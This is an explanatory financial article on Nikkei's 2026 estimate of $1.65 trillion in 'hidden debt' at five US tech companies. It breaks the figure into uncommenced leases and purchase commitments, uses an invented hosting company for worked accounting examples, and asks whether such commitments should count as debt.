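# The reaction to Nikkei's $1.65 trillion "hidden AI debt" study and the debate over Big Tech borrowing in 2026

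## What Nikkei reported, and the terms needed to read it

On 21 July 2026 Nikkei Asia, the English-language publication of the Japanese business news group Nikkei, reported that five US technology companies had an estimated $1.65 trillion of "hidden debt", or debt not shown on their balance sheets. The five are Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta (which owns Facebook), Microsoft and Oracle. Journalists and analysts call them hyperscalers, a term for companies that run very large data centres and either use the computing power themselves or rent it out. Lists of hyperscalers vary, and some tallies of their finances add related companies such as the chip maker Nvidia.

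The five companies pay for the large amount of computing power that artificial intelligence needs mainly in three ways. They spend cash from their businesses, they borrow, mostly by selling bonds, and they sign long contracts for buildings and equipment that they will pay for later. Nikkei tried to add up those contracts. Within two days, news outlets in the United States, Thailand and China had repeated its figure, which added to an existing debate about how long investors would keep buying the companies' bonds at a record pace.

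Kohei Yamada's *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (2026) drew on the companies' recent financial statements and other materials. It mainly compared the $1.65 trillion off their balance sheets with the roughly $1.35 trillion on them. The off-balance-sheet total had grown eightfold in about four years. Meta's portion was about $420 billion, nearly triple its recorded debt. Oracle's had reached $273.3 billion by the end of May, more than 30 times its level four years before. Yamada linked Oracle's rise to Stargate, a data-centre project with OpenAI for which Oracle leases sites from outside operators. He noted that the data include some estimates. The figures could soon go higher, because the other four companies were about to publish new quarterly results. Two weeks later, Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put the five companies'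 payments under leases that had not yet begun at about $1.09 trillion. Those payments were only one part of what Nikkei had counted.

An eightfold rise to $1.65 trillion implies a starting point of a little over $200 billion in 2022 and growth of about 68% a year. Oracle's multiple is so large partly because its starting point must have been below about $9 billion. Meta and Oracle together account for about 42% of the Nikkei total, which leaves about $957 billion for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. The total combines figures from different dates, since Oracle's quarter ended in May and the latest results from the other four ran only to March.

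The total comes from two kinds of contract. A purchase commitment is an agreement to buy something the supplier has not yet delivered, in this case mostly servers and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. An uncommenced lease is a signed lease on something not yet available for use, such as a data centre under construction. Under accounting rules, companies don't record either on the balance sheet until the chips arrive or the building opens.

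Nikkei did not allege that anyone had broken a rule. Yamada called the treatment "a legitimate practice under accounting rules" and reported that companies disclose the amounts in notes to their quarterly statements. The concern was that retail investors, who buy shares for themselves and not for an institution, may find the risk hard to see there. Ma (2026) retold the study in *Fortune* ten days later, in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever*. The article kept Yamada's concession and described the obligations as "not totally hidden".

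The worry has some merit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, urges beginners to read the notes. But its *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) highlights four kinds of note: accounting policies, income taxes, pensions and stock options. A beginner who followed the guide would have no particular reason to look for leases on unfinished buildings.

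Yamada reported unease among professionals too, citing an investor report by the bank Morgan Stanley and a February warning from the rating agency Moody's. Nikkei's larger concern was overheating. The companies' investment had outrun their earnings, so they were selling bonds and new shares, in addition to receiving money from institutional investors. 金融界's *AI热潮推高谷歌、微软等美国五大科技巨头隐性债务，总规模达1.65万亿美元* (2026) relayed Nikkei's point that part of the demand for AI computing was also circular. Nvidia and the big technology companies invest in data-centre operators and AI firms, which spend the money on GPUs and cloud services from those same investors. That makes it hard to tell how much final demand there is. If demand falls short once the data centres open, the buildings lose value and their owners book losses. Nikkei also brought up Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, according to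 Tom's Hardware's *AI tech companies have 'hidden debt' worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims*.

All five companies declined to comment on the rise in hidden debt, but Nikkei gave their side, which is that future revenue will cover the obligations. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had an order backlog of about $1.45 trillion, which is revenue that customers have contracted for but the companies have not yet earned. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told Nikkei that the company's investments were "not speculative".

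### A balance sheet, a bond and a note to the accounts

Millbrook Hosting, a company invented to illustrate these terms, rents out computing power. Its balance sheet lists what it owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) on a given day. Equity is what would be left for shareholders if Millbrook sold its assets and paid off its liabilities. Assets therefore always equal liabilities plus equity.

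Liabilities are a wider category than borrowings, which are money that a company has received and must repay, usually with interest. The SEC's guide includes bank loans in liabilities, along with rent, wages, taxes, money owed to suppliers, and goods or services that the company still has to provide to customers. Millbrook starts with no borrowings but has $15 million of liabilities, made up of unpaid bills, taxes it owes, and fees that customers have paid in advance.

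Then it sells a bond for $30 million. The SEC's *What Are Corporate Bonds?* describes a bond as "a debt obligation, like an IOU". Investors lend the company money, and the company legally promises to repay them. Millbrook's cash and liabilities each rise by $30 million. The amount of new bonds sold in a period is called issuance.

Suppose the bond runs for ten years and pays 5% a year, while a ten-year government bond pays 4%. The difference is the spread, which PIMCO's *Understanding Corporate Bonds* explains is the extra yield investors receive for the risk that a company might not repay. Traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so Millbrook's spread is 100 basis points and costs it $300,000 a year. Safer companies usually pay a smaller spread. Rating agencies grade borrowers by their ability to repay, and a grade of BBB- or better on S&P's scale counts as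 investment grade. If investors later became nervous and wanted 150 basis points, Millbrook's existing bond would cost the same, but borrowing another $30 million would cost $150,000 a year more than the first $30 million did. For a group of companies selling $100 billion of bonds, the same increase of half a percentage point comes to $500 million a year.

Next, Millbrook signs a 15-year lease at $6 million a year on an unfinished data centre and orders $20 million of chips for delivery when it opens. It has promised to pay $110 million in all. It has not yet received any money, the building or the chips, so its balance sheet does not change. Millbrook reports the promise as a future commitment in the notes to the accounts, which explain the financial statements.

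| Millbrook Hosting, $ million | At the start | After selling the bond | After signing the contracts | After the site opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Buildings and equipment it owns | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Right to use the leased building | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| **Total assets** | 70 | 100 | 100 | 162 |
| Bills, taxes and prepayments | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Bond | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
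| Lease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| **Total liabilities** | 15 | 45 | 45 | 107 |
| **Equity** | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Future commitments, in the notes only | 0 | 0 | 110 | 0 |

On opening day, Millbrook pays for the chips, which turns $20 million of cash into equipment. It also records the lease as both a liability and an asset, the asset being the right to use the building. The rent adds up to $90 million, but the lease is recorded at about $62 million because a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar due now. At an interest rate of 5%, fifteen yearly payments of $6 million are worth $6 million × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.05, or $62.3 million, today. So most of the $110 million is recorded on the balance sheet, as Nikkei expected of much of its total, but not all of it is recorded as debt, and the lease is recorded at less than its face amount.

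Just after Millbrook signed the contracts, a journalist could write that its hidden debt of $110 million exceeded the $45 million on its books. Nikkei made the same kind of comparison. The example points to a problem with the second number, because only $30 million of the $45 million is borrowings.

Nikkei's $1.35 trillion of recorded "debt" also looks too large to be borrowings alone. In March, *Google, Meta and the AI 'hyperscalers'* (Gerut, 2026) put the same five companies' balance-sheet debt at roughly $420 billion. S&P counted $225 billion of bonds from hyperscalers and related companies in the first half of 2026. Even if all of those bonds belonged to the five, the total would be $645 billion, less than half of Nikkei's figure. In August, *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026) reported Morgan Stanley's estimate of $770 billion for a larger group of seven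 companies, including leases already on the books. Nikkei very probably used total liabilities, or something close to them.

If so, anyone who adds the two Nikkei numbers and says that the five companies owe $3 trillion of debt is counting tax bills and customers' prepayments as loans. The claim that the off-balance-sheet amount exceeds "actual debt" would also be an understatement, because $1.65 trillion is between two and a half and four times the companies' borrowings alone.

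### From cash to borrowing

For most of their history these companies had little need to sell bonds. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, found that the five had long carried much less debt relative to their assets than other US firms. Their profits were large enough to pay for new investment. Moody's, which Ma quotes, calls the old model "asset-light" because software and intellectual property can earn a great deal without much construction.

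AI raised capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and servers, both in dollars and as a share of revenue. Aldasoro and colleagues report that free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, had recently fallen below capital expenditure. This means only that capital expenditure took more than half of the cash from operations. At the start of 2026, the five as a group could therefore still cover their investment from their own operations, but the surplus was shrinking and they planned to invest much more.

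The companies could have sold new shares instead of borrowing, but Aldasoro and colleagues think this was unattractive at the time because AI companies' share prices were volatile, the periods when a company can sell stock on good terms were short, and new shares dilute existing owners' holdings. Debt spreads the cost of a data centre over the years in which it earns money and leaves the company's cash free. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion during 2025, by Gerut's account, and it ended the year with $126.8 billion in cash, more than twice that debt. The five companies sold about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, against $40 billion in 2020. Quartz (2026) reported that by June 2026 the BIS was describing investment plans that had come to depend on debt and complex funding arrangements.

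Some of those arrangements keep the borrowing out of the company's own accounts. BIS economists describe a common form in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), the March text that Nikkei cited. The partners create a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that owns the data centre and borrows against it. The technology company takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and may add guarantees. The SPV uses the rent to pay its lenders, and most of the debt stays off the technology company's balance sheet. The economists called this "shadow borrowing" and warned that trouble at an SPV could spread to the funds, insurers and banks that finance it.

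Nikkei's example was a Meta data centre in Louisiana, which the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026) described in its own article on the hidden debt. Funds of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital joined Meta in a $27 billion venture. Meta holds 20% of the operating company, leases the site, and has agreed to compensate the investors for losses if it ends the lease. On 13 July, Meta put the total investment in the project at more than $50 billion. Nikkei counted both this kind of arrangement and orders for undelivered GPUs as hidden debt, although the first involves lenders whom Meta's promises help to repay, while a GPU order needs no lender.

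## Which contracts make up the $1.65 trillion

Two days after Nikkei's article came out, Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, rebuilt the total from company filings. Payments on leases that had not yet begun ($821.4 billion) and purchase and construction commitments ($829.2 billion) added up to $1.6507 trillion. The same two categories came to $206.3 billion in fiscal 2022, so the total had grown by a factor of 8.0015, matching the eightfold rise Nikkei reported. Leung also found that the five companies' total liabilities were $1.3500 trillion, the amount Nikkei called debt on their balance sheets. A different method would be unlikely to match all three of Nikkei's figures by chance.

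Fiscal 2022 ended in December 2022 for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, so their commitments grew over about three and a quarter years, less than the four Nikkei gave.

Kam Leung works at Finterm, a software firm that sells the financial-data tool it used for the analysis. That gives Leung a reason to publish a striking result, so the main figures need checking against the companies' filings.

### The five companies' commitments

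Alphabet (2026) reported that at the end of March it owed $75.6 billion in future payments on leases that had not begun, mostly for data centres. It had another $332.4 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations. Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that had not begun and $237.67 billion of non-cancelable commitments on the same date, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly report. These add up to $420.55 billion, which matches Nikkei's "about $420 billion". The amounts in Alphabet's and Meta's filings together make up about half of the $1.65 trillion.

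The other half is harder to check. Yamada put Oracle's total at $273.3 billion. The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt* gave $260 billion for Oracle's future lease commitments, which leaves about $13 billion for purchases. For Microsoft, Leung used $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet started as of March 2026, but $142.1 billion of purchase and construction commitments as of June 2025. The second figure was more than a year old when Nikkei published, so if those commitments had grown since, the $1.65 trillion total was too low.

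Subtracting these four companies from Leung's total leaves about $210 billion for Amazon. At the end of 2025, Amazon's table in *Commitments and Contingencies* showed $96.4 billion of uncommenced leases and $84.8 billion of unconditional purchase obligations, or $181.1 billion together. These commitments would have had to grow by 16% in three months to reach $210 billion. That is believable, because the five companies' combined uncommenced leases grew faster. Moody's had counted $662 billion of them at the end of 2025, according to *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and Leung's figure for the spring is 24% higher.

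| $ billion | Date of figures | Uncommenced leases | Purchase and construction commitments | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | March 2026 | 182.9 | 237.7 | 420.6 | Company filing |
| Alphabet | March 2026 | 75.6 | 332.4 | 408.0 | Company filing |
| Microsoft | Leases March 2026, purchases June 2025 | 196.6 | 142.1 | 338.7 | Leung |
| Oracle | May 2026 | about 260 | about 13 | 273.3 | Yamada for the total, The Next Web for the leases |
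| Amazon | Probably March 2026 | about 106 | about 104 | about 210 | What remains of Leung's totals |
| **All five** | | **821.4** | **829.2** | **1,650.7** | Leung |

The total is split almost evenly between leases and purchases, but some of the companies lean heavily toward one or the other. About 95% of Oracle's commitments are leases, mostly for buildings and often for many years. About 81% of Alphabet's are purchases, mostly of equipment, and 42% of its purchase commitments were due within a year.

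Leung found that the total includes no voluntary spending plans, such as investments a company has only said it hopes to make. But some of the contracts have little to do with AI. Alphabet's commitments include content licences, and Meta's include consumer hardware from Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division.

The companies also differ in which contracts they count. Alphabet includes open purchase orders, which suppliers have not yet filled. Amazon leaves out open orders that support its normal operations and that it can generally cancel. Nikkei added the companies' totals together, even though two companies with identical contracts could report different amounts.

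The $1.65 trillion excludes several large promises because they depend on events that may not happen. By the end of March, Alphabet had agreed to cover up to $37.4 billion of other companies' obligations if those companies failed to pay, mainly to support data centre construction. It had also agreed in principle to provide up to $33.3 billion more of this cover, and to invest $10 billion in a private company and another $30 billion if that company met certain targets. Meta might have to buy up to $14.72 billion of additional cloud capacity, or less if the provider found other customers for it. The total also excludes roughly $24 billion of infrastructure contracts that Meta signed in April, after its quarter had closed.

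### When a lease reaches the balance sheet

Under US accounting rules, a signed lease on an unfinished data centre appears only in the notes to the financial statements, as Millbrook's did. While the landlord builds the site, the tenant cannot use it and usually owes no rent, though it may pay some early. Alphabet, for example, prepaid $835 million in the first half of 2026 on leases that had not yet begun.

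The lease commences when the landlord makes the site available, and the company records the discounted payments as a liability, with a matching asset, only at that point. David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at Moody's, told Lichtenberg that the companies had "not yet received the services to trigger this liability" and had not avoided one through clever structuring.

Suppose a company agrees to pay $1 billion at the end of each year for 15 years. Before the lease begins, the company reports $15 billion in the notes. When the lease begins, it adds the present value of the payments to its liabilities, which is $10.4 billion at the 5% discount rate used in the Millbrook example. The other $4.6 billion is interest, which builds up over the life of the lease. In the first year, about $0.52 billion of the $1 billion payment covers interest and about $0.48 billion reduces the liability.

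| $ billion | Uncommenced lease, in the notes | Lease liability, on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
| After signing | 15.0 | 0 |
| When the lease begins | 0 | 10.4 |
| After 5 payments | 0 | 7.7 |
| After 10 payments | 0 | 4.3 |
| After 15 payments | 0 | 0 |

The size of the discount depends on the interest rate and the length of the lease. At 3.8%, the same payments would be worth $11.3 billion. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter lists $21.3 billion in remaining payments on operating leases that had already begun and a liability of $18.0 billion for them, about 15% less. The discount is smaller than in the invented example because these leases had only 8.4 years left on average and Alphabet discounted them at an average of 3.8%. The new data-centre leases can run longer, up to 26 years at Alphabet and 30 at Meta.

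If every uncommenced lease in the Nikkei total matched the 15-year example, the companies would record the $821.4 billion of payments as about $568 billion of liabilities. They would record these liabilities over several years, because the leases start at different times. Alphabet's start between 2026 and 2031, and some of Meta's do not start until 2036.

The lease length a company uses to calculate its liability is partly a judgement. Data-centre leases in the United States used to run for 10 to 15 years, but AI equipment typically lasts only four to six years, so the hyperscalers now ask for shorter leases with options to renew. Lichtenberg explains that a company counts a renewal period only if renewal is "reasonably certain", which in practice means a probability above 70%. If a company expects to renew but puts the probability below that, it leaves the later rent out of its liability.

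Landlords often use a residual value guarantee to protect themselves in case a tenant leaves early. If the tenant does not renew and the building is worth less than an agreed minimum, the tenant pays the difference. Meta signed leases that begin in 2029, with an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion, and guaranteed a minimum value of $28 billion for the sites. If they were worth $20 billion when Meta left, it would owe $8 billion. Meta judged such a payment not probable, so under accounting rules it recorded no liability for the guarantee.

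Moody's pointed out that, under the two tests together, a company can record neither the guarantee nor the extra years of rent. It may think renewal is likely enough that it will probably never pay under the guarantee, but not likely enough to include the additional rent. So the payments in the notes, though larger than the discounted liability, can still be too low if the company stays longer than the initial lease or has to compensate the landlord.

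### Orders for chips and power

Accountants call a purchase commitment an executory contract because the supplier still has to deliver and the buyer still has to pay. Until the supplier delivers, the buyer has neither the goods nor a bill for them, so it records no asset or liability.

When chips arrive, the buyer records the equipment and a liability for the unpaid bill. Paying the bill uses cash and adds debt only if the company borrows the money. At the end of June, Alphabet had recorded $29.1 billion of property and equipment that it had not yet paid for.

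Electricity is simpler to account for because the company uses it up. The company records a data centre's power bill as an operating expense each month, so power contracted for 2040 stays off the balance sheet until then. Some energy contracts are take-or-pay, which means the customer pays for a minimum quantity even if it uses less. Alphabet's energy agreements run for two to 26 years, with obligations as late as 2054. Alphabet and Meta leave out agreements with no fixed minimum because they cannot know how much power they will buy under them.

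Companies can't cancel most of these contracts for free, but the cost of canceling varies. Alphabet's energy agreements generally carry substantial termination fees. Leung found that some disclosures count only the minimum cancellation fee, while others include open purchase orders, minimum quantities, or payments that fall due only after a delivery or construction milestone. A $1 billion order that the buyer could cancel for $100 million might therefore add $1 billion to the total in one disclosure and $100 million in another. Meta describes its $237.67 billion of commitments as non-cancelable, and Alphabet uses the same term for its lease periods. Neither company gives the total cost of canceling all the contracts it could.

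Nikkei's total counts a dollar due in the 2040s the same as a dollar due next month, but the notes give a better idea of when the money is due. Meta expected to pay $42.25 billion of its non-cancelable commitments in the rest of 2026 and $47.65 billion in 2027, or 38% of them altogether. Of Amazon's commitments at the end of 2025 on leases that had not begun, $5.8 billion was due in 2026 and $61.7 billion, or 64%, after 2030.

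### The $1.35 trillion on the other side of the comparison

Leung could reproduce Nikkei's $1.35 trillion of recorded "debt" only by adding up every liability. Borrowings came to $430.0 billion, or 32% of it.

A company's liabilities can include large amounts that it owes but never borrowed, such as a fine from the European Commission. Alphabet's balance sheet listed $281.5 billion of liabilities at the end of June, of which $98.2 billion was long-term debt. The rest included $22.8 billion of deferred taxes, $20.3 billion owed to suppliers, $15.1 billion of pay and benefits owed to employees, and $17.4 billion for fines and settlements.

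Meta's figures show the same mistake. Nikkei wrote that Meta's hidden debt, $420 billion of commitments, was nearly triple its recorded debt, so the recorded debt must have been a little over $140 billion. But Verdict (2026) reported that Meta's long-term debt was only $83.66 billion at the end of June, about a fifth of the commitments.

Leung and Gerut probably counted different things, although Leung's $430.0 billion is close to the roughly $420 billion that Gerut reported in March. Amazon raised $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the first quarter alone (Amazon, 2026), and Alphabet raised $31.1 billion by selling notes. If Gerut had used end-of-2025 figures and the same definition as Leung, the total should have risen by far more than $10 billion. Gerut may have included some leases. Moody's, which adjusts companies' reported debt before rating them, also used a larger figure. It calculated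 that the $662 billion of uncommenced leases equalled 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt, which implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion.

Labeling the companies' total liabilities as debt makes the commitments look smaller relative to their actual debt than they are. The $1.65 trillion is 1.2 times their total liabilities, but 2.8 times their debt as adjusted by Moody's and 3.8 times their borrowings.

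However, the comparison overstates the commitments, because the $1.65 trillion counts future payments at face value while the lease liabilities within the $1.35 trillion are already discounted. Discounting the leases to roughly $568 billion and keeping the purchases at face value would reduce the $1.65 trillion to about $1.4 trillion, about as much as the liabilities already on the books. The commitments do exceed those liabilities as Nikkei measured them, but most of the gap comes from not discounting the rent.

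### How the total grew after July

Yamada had warned that new quarterly results might push the figure up, and Alphabet's did so almost immediately. Between March and June, its purchase commitments rose from $332.4 billion to $811.0 billion and its uncommenced leases rose from $75.6 billion to $85.2 billion. The combined increase of $488.2 billion was larger than Meta's entire contribution to the Nikkei total. Leung replaced Alphabet's March figures with those for June, which raised the five-company total to $2.14 trillion.

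Most of the new amount came from long-term supply agreements. Contracts with more than a year to run accounted for $707.0 billion of fixed or guaranteed commitments, and Alphabet said most of this would secure future production capacity for its infrastructure and parts of its inventory. It generally expected to complete the supply agreements by 2030. Alphabet now sells systems built around its own AI chips (TPUs), and its inventory quadrupled to $10.0 billion in six months, so some of what it has promised to buy will go to customers rather than its own data centres.

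Meta's commitments rose by about half over the same quarter. By the end of June, it had about $279 billion of uncommenced leases and $349.31 billion of non-cancelable commitments, according to BTW Media. That brings the total to about $2.35 trillion. In August, Reuters counted $1.09 trillion of uncommenced leases at the five companies. If Reuters and Leung defined these leases in the same way, Amazon's and Microsoft's had grown too, by about $163 billion.

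In October, Alphabet told investors that its purchase commitments had reached $924 billion. AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026), a summary of the call, also lists $152 billion of "pre-commencement leases and other obligations", a category that may be broader than the one in the earlier filings. If the categories are comparable, Alphabet's commitments alone were about $1.08 trillion, almost two-thirds of the total Nikkei counted for all five companies in July.

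| Figures used | Total, $ trillion |
|---|---|
| Nikkei's total, July 2026 | 1.65 |
| With Alphabet's figures for June | 2.14 |
| With Meta's figures for June | 2.35 |
| With the growth in Amazon's and Microsoft's leases that Reuters' count implies | 2.51 |
| With Alphabet's figures for September | 2.69 |

The last two rows are estimates. They still use purchase commitments from June 2025 for Microsoft and about March 2026 for Amazon, and Oracle's figures date from May, so a current total would probably be higher. Morgan Stanley had already counted about $3 trillion across a larger group of companies in August, according to Axios.

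Alphabet could spend less than these figures. It told investors on the October call that some of its contracts have variable prices and flexible volumes.

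## Whether a signed commitment is debt

None of the Nikkei total is borrowings. The five companies have not received $1.65 trillion that they must now repay, and much of what they have agreed to pay for does not exist yet. People who call the total debt anyway usually have a practical point in mind: a large payment that a company cannot avoid may get it into trouble, whatever accountants call it. Their argument has four premises:

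1. The contracts fix what the companies must pay.
2. The companies cannot get out of the contracts cheaply.
3. The payments fall due even if demand for AI disappoints.
4. Payments like these strain a company in the same way as loan repayments.

Each of the four is true of only some contracts, so "debt" is not a fair word for the whole $1.65 trillion.

### Where the premises hold

Rent is mostly fixed years ahead. Orders are less fixed, since some of Alphabet's contracts have variable prices and volumes. A bigger problem for the first premise is that both kinds of payment depend on the supplier or developer delivering. A company that has sold a bond already has the investors' money and must repay it whatever happens to those investors. But it generally owes nothing for chips that the supplier never delivers, and no rent on a building that the developer never finishes. Leung therefore prefers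 the label "disclosed but unrecognized future commitments", while accepting that some of them are "economically debt-like".

The difference would matter in an AI slump. Some developers and suppliers would probably fail before the large technology companies did. The payments for their unfinished projects would then drop out of the total, but the technology companies would still have to repay their bonds.

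A commitment can be a debt even if the buyer gets an asset in return, just as a mortgage is a debt even though the family gets a house. The asset limits the buyer's loss only if it keeps its value, and the value of AI equipment depends on demand for AI. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) estimated that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If a slump halved the value of the equipment before delivery, a company that had ordered it would lose about $2.7 billion of the $5.5 billion it had agreed to pay.

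How much a company must pay to get out of a commitment depends on the contract and the other party. Axios noted that companies could in theory renegotiate. A chip maker that hopes to sell to Microsoft for decades has a reason to let it delay a delivery, while bondholders have no such relationship to protect. But Morgan Stanley analysts found, according to Axios, that suppliers and developers borrow against the hyperscalers' commitments so they can build before the hyperscalers pay anything. A developer that has pledged 15 years of Meta's rent to its lenders cannot easily excuse Meta from paying five years of it.

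A lease on a finished data centre is the commitment most like debt, because the rent falls due whether or not anyone wants the computing power. Guarantees can be worse than debt because they cost nothing in good years and the most in bad ones, while the cost of a loan stays about the same. In August, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion at a data-centre campus in Ohio. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the conditions for payment as "specified tenant insolvency or uncured monetary default events", which are much more likely if demand for AI falls. Nikkei left guarantees out of its total, so it missed some of the most dangerous commitments while including many safer ones.

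Large leases strain companies. Two Moody's analysts warned that they reduce "financial and operating flexibility", particularly if industry conditions change fast, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). But many payments strain a company without being debt. Alphabet's and Amazon's commitments, for example, include content licences. A broadcaster that has bought five years of football rights must pay for them even if viewers lose interest, yet few people would call that a loan.

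A borrower has already received the money, and often spent it, and has only to repay it, whereas a company with a signed commitment has neither paid for the goods or services nor received them. Missing a bond payment is a default, which may allow other lenders to demand their money early, while refusing a delivery of chips usually leads to a claim for damages. If the supplier can sell the chips to someone else, its loss is little more than the difference in price.

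### A house, a power contract and a chip order

Suppose a tenant signs a three-year lease, at $2,000 a month or $72,000 total, on a house that a builder has not finished. Next door, a buyer borrows $300,000 to buy a finished house. The buyer owes the bank $300,000 from the first day, while the tenant owes nothing if the builder goes bankrupt before finishing the house, and can look for another one.

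Once the tenant moves in, the two look more alike. If both lose their jobs a year later, the tenant still owes $48,000 of rent unless the landlord finds another tenant. The buyer can sell, but if prices have fallen by 20%, the sale raises $240,000 and leaves up to $60,000 to repay. The tenant's remaining rent is close to a debt, but the tenant doesn't owe the price of the house.

A residual value guarantee changes that. If the tenant had also promised that the house would be worth at least $280,000 at the end of the lease, but it was worth only $240,000, the tenant would owe another $40,000. The tenant would carry much of an owner's risk without owning the house. Meta is in roughly this position on the leases where it has given such guarantees.

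Axios used a gentler example, a family that has agreed to rent a holiday house for the next five summers. A bank deciding whether to lend to the family would not treat the rent like a mortgage, which seems right if the rent is modest. But the Nikkei total was 3.8 times the five companies' borrowings, and a bank would surely ask about rent that came to almost four times the family's mortgage.

A take-or-pay power contract is closer to debt. Suppose a company agrees to buy 100 megawatts of electricity around the clock for 20 years at $60 per megawatt-hour, and to pay for at least 80% of it. Full use costs $52.6 million a year, so the minimum payment is $42.0 million. The company owes that minimum even if its data centre closes, though it may be able to recover some of the money by reselling the power. At a 5% interest rate, the 20 minimum payments are worth $524 million today. The power company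 could borrow against them much as it could against a loan it had made. But the customer would normally owe nothing if the power plant never opened.

A chip order that the buyer can cancel is further from debt. Suppose a $500 million order has a $100 million cancellation fee. If the chips are worth only $300 million to the buyer, it would lose $200 million by accepting them, so it cancels and pays the $100 million fee. If they are worth $450 million, the buyer takes them and loses $50 million. The buyer can lose at most $100 million, although a company might list the whole $500 million among its commitments.

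| | If the other side never delivers | If the buyer no longer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Does not arise, because the bank has already paid | Owes the whole loan, but can sell the house |
| Lease on an unbuilt house | Owes nothing | Owes the remaining rent once the house is ready |
| Take-or-pay power contract | Owes nothing | Owes the minimum payment each year |
| Cancellable chip order | Owes nothing | Owes the fee, or takes the chips and resells them |

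By this test, the $821.4 billion of leases in the Nikkei total that have not yet started will become much like debt as the buildings open, at a discounted value of very roughly $568 billion. The $829.2 billion of purchase commitments is harder to judge because it mixes take-or-pay contracts with orders that the companies could cancel, and the filings do little to clarify this. Microsoft, for example, separates about $32 billion of construction from $110 billion of other purchases, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Hidden Debt* (2026), but that split does not show what it would cost Microsoft to back out of either.

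The debt-like part of the total is probably at least about $568 billion and could be several hundred billion dollars higher. Even the lower figure is more than the $430 billion of borrowings that Leung found.

### Adding commitments to spending forecasts

Many purchase commitments are next year's capital expenditure. On 1 December, Moody's forecast that the five companies and CoreWeave, a smaller firm that rents out AI computing power, would invest about $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Part of the 2027 spending is for chips the companies have already ordered, so adding the commitments to the forecasts would count those chips twice and overstate the cost of the AI boom.

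Suppose a company plans to invest $100 billion next year, including $60 billion for chips it has already ordered. If it sells $40 billion of bonds to help pay for the chips, it will still spend $100 billion. Adding up its commitments, planned investment and new borrowing would give $200 billion.

Rent overlaps less because companies mostly count it as an operating cost, though some count leases that resemble purchases as capital expenditure. Including landlords' debt in a tally can create another overlap. If a developer borrows $5 billion to build a data centre and repays the loan with Meta's rent, adding the loan to the rent counts the same building twice.

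*AI Credit*, by the rating agency KBRA, avoids the first problem by comparing the commitments with money the companies had already spent. KBRA put seven companies' capital expenditure at $574 billion through June 2026 and judged that their commitments extended "well beyond" that spending and their existing debt.

Signing a contract still matters even when it adds nothing to planned spending, because the company can then cut that spending only on terms that the contract allows or the supplier accepts. In the example, the company could easily drop the $40 billion of its $100 billion plan that is not under contract, but it would have to negotiate or pay to drop the other $60 billion.

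### How the rating agencies treat the contracts

When outside investors finance a data centre and a company leases it, investors and rating agencies often treat the lease as debt, whatever the accounting rules require, according to the property news site GlobeSt. Rating agencies already adjust companies' reported debt for obligations they think belong there, so the question for them is when to include a lease and at what amount.

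The $662 billion of uncommenced leases in Moody's February report equaled 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt, but Moody's did not add it to that debt. Lichtenberg reported that Moody's said it might make a special adjustment later, based on the cash it expected the companies to pay out. The 113% figure also uses undiscounted rent. If the leases matched the 15-year example used earlier, their present value would be about $458 billion, or 78% of adjusted debt.

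Moody's and S&P disagreed over how to treat the debt for Meta's data centre in Louisiana. Beignet Investor, the SPV that borrowed to build it, hired S&P to analyse the deal. S&P thought the site was so important to Meta that it would normally have counted the debt as Meta's. It decided not to, IFR reported, because the deal gave Meta enough choice about whether to stay. S&P also counted Meta's residual value guarantee as zero, since an outside appraisal valued the site well above the guaranteed minimum. David Gonzales of Moody's said the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction".

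S&P gave weight to Meta's right to leave, while Moody's focused more on what Meta would probably do. S&P's treatment of the guarantee looks weak because Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for AI collapsed, which would also lower the value of the data centre. An appraisal from before the slump would be a poor guide to what Meta owed. S&P said it would keep monitoring the guarantee and might change its treatment.

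Ma reported that by July Moody's was using stronger language, describing off-balance-sheet deals as debt-equivalent liabilities and putting them at $1.2 trillion, including more than $820 billion for data centres still under construction. The total probably consists of leases alone, because Ma mentions the rent that companies will have to pay, and the $820 billion almost exactly matches Leung's figure for uncommenced leases. The $820 billion is also about 68% of the total, the same share as in February, when Moody's counted $969 billion of leases, $662 billion of which had not begun.

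If that is right, the remaining $380 billion or so is rent on leases that have begun, and the companies already record most of it on their balance sheets at a discounted value. Moody's would also have applied "debt-equivalent" to leases but not to chip orders, so its usage would support calling about half of the Nikkei total debt-like. Moody's did not think the companies' investment-grade ratings were in imminent danger.

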